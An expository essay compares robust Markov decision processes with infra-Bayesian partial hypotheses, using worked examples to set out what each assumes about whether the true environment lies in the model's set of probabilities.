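# Does the true environment have to be in the set? Robust Markov decision processes and infra-Bayesian partial hypotheses compared

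## Background: learning to act, realizability and sets of probabilities

Robust Markov decision processes and infra-Bayesianism are frameworks for acting well when the probabilities that govern an environment are not known exactly. Both replace a single probability distribution with a set of distributions and judge a course of action by how it does under the worst one in the set. Robust Markov decision processes come from operations research, where the problem is usually that a model was estimated from too little data. Infra-Bayesianism comes from research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It addresses environments more complicated than any model the agent could hold.

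### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that acts repeatedly in a changing situation. At each step the agent observes the current state, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The transition kernel gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which may depend on the whole history or only on the current state.

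Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. The states are a start, a good state and a bad state. From the start, action 1 leads to the good state with probability p and to the bad state with probability 1 − p, and action 2 swaps the two probabilities. From the good or the bad state, either action leads back to the start. The agent earns 1 each time it leaves the good state and nothing otherwise.

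We compare policies by their expected total reward, which is the average over all possible courses of events, weighted by their probabilities. Because play never ends, we discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, with γ below 1. The first chance of a reward comes after one step and another follows every two steps, so with γ = 0.9, always playing action 1 is worth p × 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.74p. If p is 0.8, action 1 is worth 3.79 and action 2 is worth 0.95.

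Now suppose the agent has estimated p at 0.55 from a handful of observations, but the real value is 0.4. It plays action 1 because 0.55 is more than half. Action 1 earns 1.89, and action 2 would have earned 2.84. The agent planned correctly from its estimate but earned a third less than it could have.

Many learning problems replace discounting with episodes, in which play runs for a fixed number of steps and then starts afresh, as in repeated games of Go. Without restarts, a single mistake can be permanent. Brittany Gelb's tutorial *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) borrows an example from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in which going left on the first move leads to heaven forever and going right leads to hell forever. In a mirror-image environment, the directions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which of the two environments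 it is in can find out only by making the first move, which it can't undo. With episodes, a wrong first move would ruin only one episode.

### Regret and its benchmark

Regret measures what a learner loses by not knowing the environment from the start. It is the reward of some benchmark minus the reward the learner receives, usually summed over rounds or episodes. A learner that falls short by a fixed amount every round has regret proportional to the number of rounds, T. If regret grows like √T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. For example, a regret of √T over 10,000 rounds is 100, or 0.01 per round. Theorists usually count learning as successful if regret grows more slowly than T.

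The choice of benchmark therefore matters. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, the benchmark is the policy of an agent that knows the true environment. When the environment may change its behaviour adversarially from round to round, researchers typically use the best single action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, use the highest reward an agent could guarantee if it knew the limits on the environment's behaviour but not the behaviour itself.

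A regret bound is meaningful only if its benchmark is stated. Suppose a learner collects a reward of 60 over 100 rounds, when the best fixed action in hindsight would have collected 70 and an agent who knew only the limits could have guaranteed 50. The learner's regret is 10 against the best action in hindsight and −10 against the guarantee, and a bound on one may imply little about the other. The choice of benchmark can also determine whether learning is feasible. Appel and Kosoy point to a family of problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the horizon, and they adopt the guaranteed value as their benchmark partly to avoid that result.

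### Realizability and misspecification

A learner begins with a hypothesis class, the set of descriptions of the environment that it considers. Realizability is the assumption that this class contains a correct description. A Bayesian learner spreads a prior probability over the class and updates it as observations arrive. If the true environment has positive prior probability, the prior has a grain of truth. Gelb's essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* cites a classical theorem of Blackwell and Dubins for this case. As long as the learner sticks to its policy, its predictions about the results of that policy converge to the truth, though it may stay wrong forever about actions it never tries. The theorem no longer applies if the prior is misspecified, meaning that the true environment has prior probability zero.

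The harm done by misspecification depends on the environment, as Gelb shows with a coin. The learner assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has a fixed bias, with all biases equally likely at the outset. After h heads in n flips, it therefore predicts heads on the next flip with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. For a real coin, this prediction converges to the true bias.

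If the flips instead strictly alternate between heads and tails, no hypothesis in the class describes them. The prediction settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is the best answer the class contains.

Then let the runs double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on. After seven flips the learner has seen five heads and two tails, so it gives heads a probability of 6/9, and then sees eight tails in a row. At the end of each run the rule gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that is about to disappear, and it keeps favouring that outcome for roughly the first third of the next run. In the run of 1,024 heads, for example, it favours tails for the first 341 flips. More data does not help, because the stretches of error double along with the runs. The observed frequency of heads swings between about one third and two thirds for ever, so there is no bias for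 the learner to find.

Surprisingly, the rule does slightly better on average than always answering one half. It favors the correct outcome for the last two thirds of each run, and its mean squared error tends to about 0.22, compared with 0.25 for the constant answer. But the learner no longer has any guarantee about its accuracy at a particular moment. Anyone free to choose when to bet against it could wait for the start of each run and win hundreds of bets in a row.

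Gelb treats misspecification as normal for an agent in the real world. An agent cannot hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent can perform, and a world that contains the agent, or rivals who model it, takes more. A reader of the essay objected that learning need not involve simulating anything. Suppose a learner must distinguish two functions on graphs, one giving the size of the largest fully connected group of vertices and the other the size of the largest group with no connections. No efficient method is known for computing either in general, yet a single question about a fully connected graph is enough to tell them apart. The reply in the comments accepted the example but called such cases contrived. An agent's designers would still have to find a class that they could write down, that the agent could learn, and that included an exact description of the universe.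 That seems right for open-ended environments, but less so for a warehouse or a board game, where a modest class may well contain the truth or something very close to it.

One established response is agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and requires the learner only to do about as well as the best strategy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) report in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that this works in parts of learning theory but usually requires an infeasible amount of data in reinforcement learning. Another response is to keep a hypothesis class but let each hypothesis describe the environment only partially.

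### Credal sets and the worst case

The mathematical tool for committing to less is the credal set, which is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. A closed set includes its boundary, and a convex set includes every mixture of its members. According to Kosoy and Pathak, the name comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, and Peter Walley built a general theory of "imprecise probability" around such sets. When there are only two possible outcomes, one number determines a distribution, so a credal set is an interval.

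Take a pump that fails on a given day with a probability somewhere between 0.08 and 0.2, and suppose that nobody can say more than that. The worst-case expectation of a reward is the lowest expected value that any distribution in the set gives it. For a credal set Ψ and a reward function f, Appel and Kosoy write it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\Psi}[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f].$$

A contract that pays 1 if the pump works has a worst-case expectation of 0.8, since the failure probability could be as high as 0.2. A contract that pays 1 if the pump fails has a worst-case expectation of 0.08. These add up to 0.88, although someone holding both contracts is certain to receive 1. The difference of 0.12 is the width of the interval.

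No single probability behaves like this. Averaging over the set, with every value between 0.08 and 0.2 treated as equally likely, gives a failure probability of 0.14, so the contracts are worth 0.86 and 0.14, which add up to 1 again. Asked on the podcast AXRP in 2021 why one could not simply average over the set, Vanessa Kosoy answered that averaging always leaves one distribution, with definite predictions even about the parts of the world the agent cannot model. With a credal set, the worst distribution depends on the payoff being evaluated. Requiring the set to be convex does not change the minimum expected value, because a mixture's expected value lies between those of the distributions it combines.

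Gelb's essay describes a betting game in which the two treatments recommend different actions. A powerful predictor called Omega chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask, each with an even chance of "yes". The player may bet on an answer or decline. A correct bet wins 1.10 and a wrong one loses 1. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his answer has no influence on the truth, so he puts his chance of being right at one half and expects to gain 0.05 a round. But whatever answers he has in mind, he will be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask one that he gets wrong. His real expectation is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of 0.475. Ingrid uses a credal set that leaves open how Omega chooses. Every bet then has a negative worst-case expectation, while declining has an expectation of zero, so she declines.

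Bob could save himself by supposing that his answer somehow affects the truth, which the essay calls an odd thing to have to believe. Ingrid's caution has a drawback too, because if Omega picked questions by tossing a coin, she would be giving up 0.05 a round for nothing. Whether the worst case is a sensible guide depends on how the set came about, and on whether something in the environment pushes towards the worst probabilities in it.

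### Two traditions

Operations researchers took up worst-case planning because of estimation error. In *Robust dynamic programming* (technical report 2002, journal version 2005), Iyengar observed that planners estimate transition probabilities from historical data and then treat the estimates as exact. He assigned a set of next-state distributions to each state and action, and valued a policy by its minimum expected reward over those sets. Others had put bounds on transition probabilities since 1973. Iyengar's theory also drew on the work of economists, including Gilboa and Schmeidler, who had studied decision-makers with several priors at once.

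Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) independently showed, in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, that for well-chosen sets the robust problem takes almost no more computation than the ordinary one. Their shorter paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, describes the problem as a game between a controller and "nature", which picks the transition probabilities from the permitted set. Such an MDP is now called a robust MDP, and the permitted set of transition kernels is its uncertainty set.

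Infra-Bayesianism began in 2020, when Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, published *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They started from the problem of non-realizability. An agent that cannot learn the whole environment might still learn some property of it, and knowing that property might be enough to act well. Their hypotheses are therefore partial, fixing some features of the environment and leaving the rest open. Kosoy told AXRP that the main novelty was bringing imprecise probability, already familiar in decision theory and economics, into reinforcement learning theory.

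Appel and Kosoy have since connected the two lines of research by naming robust MDPs as the basis of their own approach. They claim to make the realizability assumption "much weaker and more realistic", but not to remove it. A robust MDP's guarantee holds only for environments inside its uncertainty set. An infra-Bayesian learner needs at least one hypothesis whose constraints the environment obeys. Are these the same assumption? Where the assumption holds, how much regret does each approach allow, against which benchmark, and with what kind of data?

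## What a robust Markov decision process assumes about the real environment

Suppose the agent in the three-state example knows only that p, the probability that action 1 leads from the start to the good state, lies between 0.4 and 0.7. At 0.4, as before, action 1 is worth 1.89 and action 2 is worth 2.84. At 0.7, action 1 is worth 3.32 and action 2 is worth 1.42. Action 1 has the higher minimum, so a robust planner ranks it above action 2. Tossing a fair coin before every choice has a higher minimum than either action, because the good state then comes up half the time and the policy is worth 2.37 whatever p is.

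In general, write R(π, P) for the expected discounted reward of policy π under transition kernel P, and 𝒫 for the uncertainty set. The robust planning problem, as Grand-Clément sets it out, is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi, P).$$

The minimum is a policy's worst-case value, and the maximum is the highest worst-case value of any policy, called the robust value. In the example, the robust value is 2.37 because nature can set p to 0.5, where the two actions are equally good and no policy has a value above 2.37.

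### Rectangularity and the robust Bellman equation

This problem is very hard for an arbitrary uncertainty set. Grand-Clément shows that even finding the worst-case value of one given policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve many other problems that have no known efficient method. The difficulty comes from links between states, since a choice by nature that hurts the agent in one state may require a choice that helps the agent in another.

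Researchers therefore usually assume rectangularity, which means that each state and action has its own set of possible next-state distributions, and the choice from one set doesn't restrict the choice from another. Finding the worst case then splits into one small minimisation per state and action, and the agent can find its best policy one state at a time. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) traces this form of the assumption to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui.

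Let 𝒫(s,a) be the set of next-state distributions that nature may use after action a in state s, and let r(s,a) be the reward. The robust value V(s) of starting in state s then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P_{s,a} \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P_{s,a}(s')\, V(s') \Big].$$

Without the minimum, this is the equation for an ordinary MDP. A planner can solve it by guessing a value for every state, computing the right-hand side, and using the results as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge, and the equation has exactly one solution.

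Making the uncertainty set rectangular can lower the robust value, as it does in the three-state example. There, a single number p governs both actions, so a p that is bad for action 1 is good for action 2. To make the set rectangular, we must let action 1 reach the good state with any probability from 0.4 to 0.7 and, independently, let action 2 reach it with any probability from 0.3 to 0.6. The worst case is now the lower end of both ranges. The good state is always worth exactly 1 more than the bad one, so the Bellman equation for the start reduces to V = 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.9V), which gives 1.89. Tossing a coin to choose the action no longer helps, and is worth only 1.66. The robust value drops from 2.37 to 1.89 because the larger set includes kernels that are bad for both actions at once, which the agent knew could not happen.

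Goyal and Grand-Clement make the same complaint about applications in which a few common factors drive many transitions. In their smallest case, two states share one unknown next-state distribution, but the rectangular set lets nature choose a different one for each state. A weaker form, s-rectangularity, requires independence between states but allows links between the actions in a state. The original three-state example satisfies it. Planning is still tractable for many such sets, though the best policy may have to randomise, as with the coin toss.

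### Where the uncertainty set comes from

A planner can compute a robust value for any set 𝒫, however it was chosen. The value's relevance to the real environment depends on containment, the assumption that the real transition probabilities lie inside 𝒫. The reasons for believing this assumption differ with the source of the set.

**Estimated frequencies.** Suppose the agent has tried action a in state s on n occasions and recorded how often each next state followed. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, give the standard recipe. The set contains every distribution whose L1 distance from the recorded frequencies (the sum of the absolute differences) is at most

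$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\log\frac{S A\, 2^{S}}{\delta}},$$

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With radii of this size, the real distributions all lie in their sets with probability at least 1 − δ. For the three-state example with δ = 0.05 and 100 tries of each action, ψ comes to 0.37. Nature can shift half of that from the good state to the bad one, so an estimate of 0.55 leaves p free to be as low as about 0.37. With 10,000 tries the lower limit would be 0.53.

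Containment here follows from a statistical theorem, which assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution for each state and action, and that the agent will later act in the environment that produced them. Russel and colleagues also describe a Bayesian construction, which draws many candidate kernels from the posterior distribution and takes the smallest ball holding the required share of them. Whether that ball can be trusted to contain the true kernel depends on how good the prior is. On RiverSwim, a small test problem, the Bayesian L1 set guaranteed a much higher return at 95% confidence than the L1 set from the formula (2,278 compared with 490).

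Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, put a separate confidence interval around every unknown transition probability. If there are U probabilities to estimate, they allow each interval a β/U chance of missing the true value. The chance that at least one interval misses is then at most β, because it cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. Where the agent has no observations, the set contains every possible distribution, so it must include the true one, and nature can choose any of them.

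The method also assumes that the environment has a particular structure. In a factored MDP, a state is a list of components, such as the machines in a network, and each component changes independently of the others given the current state and action. This lets the agent pool its observations. On an aircraft collision problem, 60,000 sample trajectories gave the guarantee that a method without the factored structure reached only after a million. But the set can now contain the real environment only if the independence assumption holds. If a power cut can bring down all the machines together, the real kernel is not a product of separate probabilities. It then lies outside the set, which contains only such products, however wide the intervals are.

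**A simulator.** Often the agent trains in a simulator and acts somewhere else. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, draw the set around the simulator's kernel. If p is the simulator's next-state distribution for some state and action, the permitted distributions are all those of the form

$$(1-R)\,p + R\,q,$$

where q is any distribution whatever and R is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. Nature can thus replace the simulator's behaviour with the worst possible outcome a fraction R of the time. A little algebra turns this into a test for containment: in reality, every next state must be at least 1 − R times as likely as in the simulator. With R = 0.1, an event to which the simulator assigns probability 0.5 must really have a probability of at least 0.45, while an event that never happens in the simulator may have a probability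 of up to 0.1.

*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) uses a ball instead. It assumes that the real and simulated distributions differ by at most ρ in total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. When R and ρ are equal, the ball includes every distribution in Wang and Zou's set. Wang and Zou conclude from this that the ball is less conservative, which looks like a mistake, because adding distributions to the set can lower the worst-case value but never raise it.

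More simulation cannot show that either kind of set contains the true environment. A million simulated runs estimate p very precisely but do not reduce the uncertainty about how far p is from reality. Only data from the target environment, or knowledge of how the simulator was built and what it simplifies, can justify R or ρ.

**Expert judgement.** Engineers might supply the bounds, as with the pump's daily failure probability of 0.08 to 0.2. Schnitzer and colleagues use the term "interval MDP" for a robust MDP with a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability. The planner treats these bounds the same way whether they come from counts or from a person. Shazman and colleagues also allow ρ to be set from domain knowledge. The set then contains the true environment if the experts are right about every state and action in the model. That conclusion has no confidence level unless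 someone has checked how often such experts' intervals contain the truth.

### A floor on performance

The basic guarantee takes one line to prove. Let P° be the real kernel and suppose that it belongs to 𝒫. Then for every policy π,

$$R(\pi, P^{\circ}) \;\ge\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi, P),$$

because the minimum over a set is never larger than the value at one of its members. If π solves the robust planning problem, the right-hand side is the robust value. The policy therefore earns at least its robust value, on average, in the real environment.

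When the set is built from data, it may miss the true model, so the guarantee is probabilistic. Theorem 3 of Schnitzer and colleagues shows that if the set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − β, then with at least that probability the robust policy's true value is no lower than its computed robust value in every state. This follows from the one-line argument, which applies whenever the set contains the true model. In their experiments β is 0.0001, so at most one dataset in 10,000 should yield a set that misses the true model. This probability describes the randomness in collecting the data. The policy can still earn less than its computed robust value in an unlucky run, because the guarantee is about expected reward.

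Adding kernels to a set preserves containment and can only lower the floor. Schnitzer and colleagues use this when the exact set is too difficult to compute with, replacing it with a larger, simpler one. On a stock-trading problem, the exact robust value was 25.43, and their crudest enlargement gave 17.60. Both are valid floors, but the higher one is much more useful. At the extreme, we could let both actions in the three-state example reach the good state with any probability from 0 to 1, independently of each other. The set would then certainly contain the true kernel, but the floor would be zero.

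The argument guarantees only a floor on the robust policy's value, not that the policy comes close to the best one for the real kernel. In the version where a single p between 0.4 and 0.7 governs both actions, if p is really 0.7, the coin-tossing policy earns exactly the guaranteed 2.37, while an agent that knew p would play action 1 and earn 3.32. A small set limits this shortfall, because the best value in the real environment cannot exceed the best value under the most favourable kernel in the set. With a wide set, the robust policy may fall far short of the best policy and still meet its guarantee.

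The floor is guaranteed if the true environment is in the set, but it can also hold when the environment is outside it. For example, if p were 0.8, which is outside the range, the coin toss would still be worth 2.37. Showing what holds more generally when the true environment is outside the set requires separate arguments.

### Nature that chooses once and nature that keeps choosing

So far, nature has chosen one kernel before play begins and kept it throughout. Nature might instead choose a new kernel from the set at every step, perhaps in response to the history so far. Wang and Zou define robust value this way, with a sequence of kernels P₀, P₁, P₂, … that amounts to a policy for nature.

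Time-varying nature can choose the same kernel every time, so it can lower the agent's return at least as much as fixed nature can. Grand-Clément proves that the robust value is the same against both if 𝒫 is closed and rectangular across states and actions, even when time-varying nature sees the current state and action before it chooses.

Letting nature vary its choices over time doesn't weaken the agent's guarantee, because nature also faces a Markov decision process. Suppose that the agent's policy depends only on the current state. Nature's state is then the agent's current state and action, its options are the distributions in 𝒫(s,a), and its reward is the agent's loss. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that ignores history, so nature has a best reply that uses the same distribution every time it meets a given state and action. Rectangularity ensures that these separate choices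 form one kernel in 𝒫, so nature could cause the same loss if it had to fix a single kernel in advance. Against fixed nature, some policy that depends only on the current state is already optimal for the agent, and that policy keeps its guarantee when nature can vary.

Wang and Zou credit Nilim and El Ghaoui with the theorem that, when nature chooses a sequence of kernels, the value does not depend on whether the agent or nature commits to a policy first. They credit the Bellman equation for this time-varying problem to Iyengar as well. Russel and colleagues give the same equation for a fixed kernel. Since the equation has only one solution, the time-varying and fixed-kernel values must be equal.

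The equality can fail for other sets. Suppose p in the three-state example can only be 0 or 1. Against fixed nature, the agent can choose its first action by a coin toss, observe the next state, and know p from then on. With γ = 0.9 this is worth 4.29, out of a possible 4.74. Against time-varying nature, the first move reveals nothing about the next, and the agent can guarantee only 2.37. This set is s-rectangular but not convex. For closed, convex, s-rectangular sets, Grand-Clément shows that the equality holds as long as nature chooses before seeing the agent's action.

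When the set links the transition probabilities of different states, fixed and time-varying nature can produce different worst-case returns, even if the set is convex and the agent has no decisions to make. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, A and B, and gives the agent a reward of 1 whenever it stays where it is. The set contains one kernel that sends everything to A, one that sends everything to B, and all mixtures of the two. Starting in A, time-varying nature can send the agent to B, then to A, then to B again, and so on, which keeps its return at 0. Fixed nature must use a single probability λ of going to A from either state. With γ = 0.9, the agent's return is then 18λ² − 17λ + 9, which is never below 4.98. Making the set rectangular adds the kernel that always swaps the states, so fixed nature can also keep the return at 0 and the gap disappears.

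### Environments with a memory

The equality matters because time-varying nature covers many environments that no single kernel describes. Suppose a pump's daily chance of failing is 0.08 when it is new and rises to 0.2 as its bearings wear, but the model has only the states "working" and "failed". The pump is not Markovian in those states, because its chance of failing depends on its age as well as on whether it worked today. But that chance lies in the engineers' interval every day, whatever happened before, so time-varying nature could have chosen the pump's behavior, and the performance floor applies to it.

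The general condition is that, after every possible history, the real probabilities of the next modelled state, given that history and the agent's action, lie in 𝒫(s,a). Under this condition, the one-line proof still holds with nature's policies in place of kernels. For a rectangular set, the robust value is the same whether nature chooses a kernel or a policy, so the agent does not have to recompute it.

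This makes containment a much wider assumption than it first appears, but it also changes what counts as evidence for it. Suppose action 1 leads alternately to the bad state and the good state. The recorded frequency of the good state approaches one half, and a confidence region built from the data shrinks around that value. Yet given the history, the real probability of the good state is always either 0 or 1, which is far outside the region once there is enough data. If the bad state comes first, always playing action 1 is worth 2.12, less than the 2.37 that its worst-case value over the shrinking set approaches. The formula for the region's radius assumes independent draws from one distribution, and these outcomes are not independent. An engineer's interval can be safer in this respect, provided the engineer meant it to hold each day whatever came before, rather than as a long-run average.

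### What the planner takes as given

The set of states is fixed from the start. Russel and colleagues assume full access to the states and actions and treat only the transition probabilities as uncertain. Schnitzer and colleagues also assume a known state space. As the pump example shows, the states need not capture everything that affects the future. But the agent must be able to tell which modelled state it is in, its rewards must depend only on modelled states and actions, and the list of states must be complete. If the pump can also leak and the leak has costs of its own, no distribution over "working" and "failed" accounts for those costs, so widening the interval does not help.

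The uncertainty set must also be fixed before planning starts. Wang and Zou note that the early work assumed a known set, and they relax this assumption only in part. Their algorithm learns the simulator's kernel from samples while it learns the policy, but the designer still supplies R. Schnitzer and colleagues can rebuild the set whenever new data arrive, but each round of planning treats the latest version as fixed. The optimal policy for a rectangular set can depend on the current state alone, so during play the agent needs its observations only to identify that state. The planning problem includes no other set that the agent could switch to if its observations began to contradict the one it was given.

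## What an infra-Bayesian hypothesis assumes about the real environment

A robust planner uses one given uncertainty set throughout, whereas an infra-Bayesian learner starts with many sets and has to learn by acting which of them the environment obeys. Infra-Bayesianism began as an answer to non-realizability, which Kosoy described on AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) as the situation where "you cannot assume that the environment is in your hypothesis class". Its definitions replace that assumption with a weaker one, without which nothing would connect the learner's hypotheses with the world.

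### Why an exact description is out of reach

The case against exact realizability is that a learner cannot use an exact description of a world that contains it. As Kosoy put it to AXRP, the agent is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space. To use a hypothesis, a learner has to compute its predictions, so each of its hypotheses must take less computation than the learner as a whole. An exact description of a world that contains the learner must reproduce everything the learner does, so it takes at least as much computation as the learner.

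She also gave a version that does not depend on how much computation is needed. If somebody tells you what you are about to do, you can do the opposite, so nobody can give a correct prediction to a person who behaves this way.

In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb applies the argument to agents that modify themselves and to agents that model one another. An agent that rewrites its own code needs a model of itself, and that model cannot be perfect. Omega and Bob cannot both model each other perfectly, because Bob's model of Omega would then have to include a perfect model of Bob.

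Kosoy and Pathak describe a related difficulty in games. Suppose Alice and Bob play rock-paper-scissors repeatedly, and each assumes that the other always makes the same move. A good learner would watch for a few rounds and then play the winning reply. But a player who does this doesn't always make the same move, so if Alice and Bob are both good learners, they are both wrong about each other. Adding such learners to the class may not help, since doing well against them may take a strategy outside the enlarged class. The grain of truth problem is to find a general and natural class that contains its own good learners, and Kosoy and Pathak consider it open. There has been some progress with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. Kosoy told AXRP that this solution is fragile, because the agents must agree beforehand on the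 oracle and the kind of prior.

The computational argument has a gap, however, because a learner can sometimes identify a function that it could never compute, as the example of the two graph functions showed. The reader who raised this example concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the class as a whole, not on how hard its individual members are to compute. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that designers can't simply pick a convenient class. People build learning algorithms because they don't know much of what they want the agent to know, and because writing down even what they do know takes too much labour, so they need a very broad class that contains little specific information. This is a judgement about what designers can achieve and doesn't prove that exact realizability is impossible.

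A class that doesn't contain the true environment might still be good enough if it comes close. Appel and Kosoy discuss regret bounds that allow for this by adding a term that is proportional to the number of rounds and grows with the distance between the environment and the class. They object that the model typically has to be accurate in every state, whereas realistic approximations are often inaccurate outside particular regions.

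### Describing part of the environment

On AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of a world that produces an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0. The corresponding set contains every probability distribution that gives this probability 1, whatever probabilities it assigns to the odd-numbered bits. Those bits could follow a pattern that no computer can work out, and the hypothesis would still be true and easy to use.

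A Bayesian agent that cares only about the even-numbered bits still needs a distribution over the odd-numbered ones. Every distribution the agent can work with is computationally simple, so the agent is certain that the world is simple too. Kosoy calls this belief dogmatic and false. Appel explains infra-Bayesian hypotheses as properties that reality may have, so an agent can assume that a property holds without assuming anything else about reality.

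Appel and Kosoy's definition makes this exact. Let 𝒜 be the set of actions, 𝒪 the set of possible observations and □𝒪 the collection of all credal sets over 𝒪. A partial hypothesis is a function

$$M : \mathcal{A} \to \square\mathcal{O},$$

which assigns a credal set M(a) to each action a. The learner's hypothesis class ℋ is a set of such functions. An environment θ assigns a single distribution θ(h)(a) to each action a after each history h of earlier actions and observations. The environment is consistent with M if

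$$\theta(h)(a) \in M(a) \quad \text{for every history } h \text{ and action } a,$$

and M is then true. Nature may pick a different distribution from M(a) every time, and its choice may depend on everything the agent has done so far. An ordinary probabilistic hypothesis is the special case in which every M(a) has only one member. For tasks with several steps, an "action" can be a policy for a whole episode and an "observation" can be everything that happens in it.

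The consistency condition closely resembles containment for a robust MDP with time-varying nature, where M(a) replaces 𝒫(s,a). But the environment has to satisfy the condition for only one member of ℋ.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates partial hypotheses with traffic lights. One road leads from a residential district to the beach and another to the cinema. A third road crosses both, with lights at each crossing. Every day the city sets the lengths of the lights, and its reward is minus the total time drivers wait at red. Residents make a steady number of leisure trips on average, but they choose between the beach and the cinema for reasons that are hard to predict, such as the weather, the films and the lights themselves. Each hypothesis therefore specifies the expected traffic on the crossing road and the expected total number of leisure trips, but not how those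 trips divide between the two destinations.

Such a hypothesis can determine the expected total wait at the lights without specifying how the residents divide. Suppose traffic on each road is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and the expected traffic is 0.5 on the crossing road and 0.6 for leisure trips in total. If every light lasts one minute, a driver meets a red light half the time and then waits half a minute on average, so the average wait per crossing is a quarter of a minute. Leisure drivers pass one crossing and drivers on the crossing road pass two, so the expected total wait is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.40.

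If the city instead makes beach drivers wait through a two-minute red light, the total is 0.36 when everybody goes to the cinema and 0.61 when everybody goes to the beach. An agent that knows only the two numbers judges this plan by its worst case, 0.61, and prefers the one-minute lights. If every light must last between one and two minutes, no plan has a better worst case than 0.40.

A partial hypothesis can also fix conditional probabilities. In an example from the same thesis, a doctor adjusts the doses of several drugs for a patient with three symptoms, A, B and C. The hypothesis gives the probability of A under each treatment, and the probability of C for each combination of A and B. It puts no limit on the probability of B, which may depend on the patient's history in ways nobody understands.

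### True hypotheses and how much they promise

Kosoy's traffic hypotheses contradict one another if their numbers differ, so at most one of them is true. But Appel and Kosoy point out that an environment can be consistent with several members of a class. For example, suppose the city also considers some vaguer hypotheses and a more specific one, and the residents always go to the beach. Then all the hypotheses in this table are true.

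| What the hypothesis fixes | Lowest total wait the city can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 |
| Crossing traffic of 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Crossing traffic of 0.5 and 0.6 leisure trips in total | 0.40 |
| Crossing traffic of 0.5 and 0.6 leisure trips, all to the beach | 0.36 |

If some residents go to the cinema instead, the most specific hypothesis is false but the others remain true. If people also go out more in summer than in winter, no single number describes the expected total of leisure trips, so the hypothesis that guarantees 0.40 is false as well. The city can still rely on the guarantee for the crossing road, a wait of at most 0.75.

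The trivial hypothesis fixes nothing. It permits every distribution after every action, so every environment is consistent with it. An agent using it is guaranteed only the highest reward that any action earns under its least favourable outcome. In the traffic example this is a wait of 1.00, because one-minute lights limit the wait however heavy the traffic is. If every action can lead to the worst possible outcome, the agent is guaranteed only the lowest possible reward.

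Adding the trivial hypothesis to a class ensures that the class contains a true hypothesis, but this alone doesn't help a learner. The substantial assumption is that some informative hypothesis is true. In this literature, "non-realizable" therefore has the restricted meaning that no hypothesis in the class describes the environment completely, though at least one useful hypothesis is true of it. Kosoy and Pathak state that their class still contains a ground-truth hypothesis, although each hypothesis specifies the environment only partially. In reply to readers' questions about this, Kosoy said that the truth is outside her hypothesis class, but that the class probably contains a non-trivial coarsening of it, meaning a description that keeps only some of the truth's features.

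Realizability is then a matter of degree, measured by how much the best true hypothesis guarantees. The summer crowds raise the city's guaranteed wait from 0.40 to 0.75 but do not remove the guarantee. If a Bayesian's class has only one true member and a change in the environment makes it false, the convergence theorem for realizable environments no longer applies.

A partial hypothesis can leave much of the environment unspecified, but whatever it does specify must be exactly true. If the expected traffic on the crossing road is 0.50 on most days and 0.51 on some, the hypothesis that fixes it at 0.5 is false. The city could instead allow anything from 0.45 to 0.55, which would raise the guaranteed wait from 0.75 to 0.775. That is a small increase for the planner, but a class built from such ranges may be harder to learn. Kosoy warns that regret bounds are often poor when the reward is the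 only feedback and each hypothesis is an inequality on the expected reward.

### What counts as learning

Kosoy and Pathak describe learning as a game against an adversary. Before play begins, the adversary secretly picks a hypothesis from the class. In each round, the learner chooses an action, and the adversary chooses any distribution that the hypothesis permits for that action. The learner then sees an outcome drawn from this distribution. A class is learnable if there is a single learner whose maximin regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whichever hypothesis the adversary picked.

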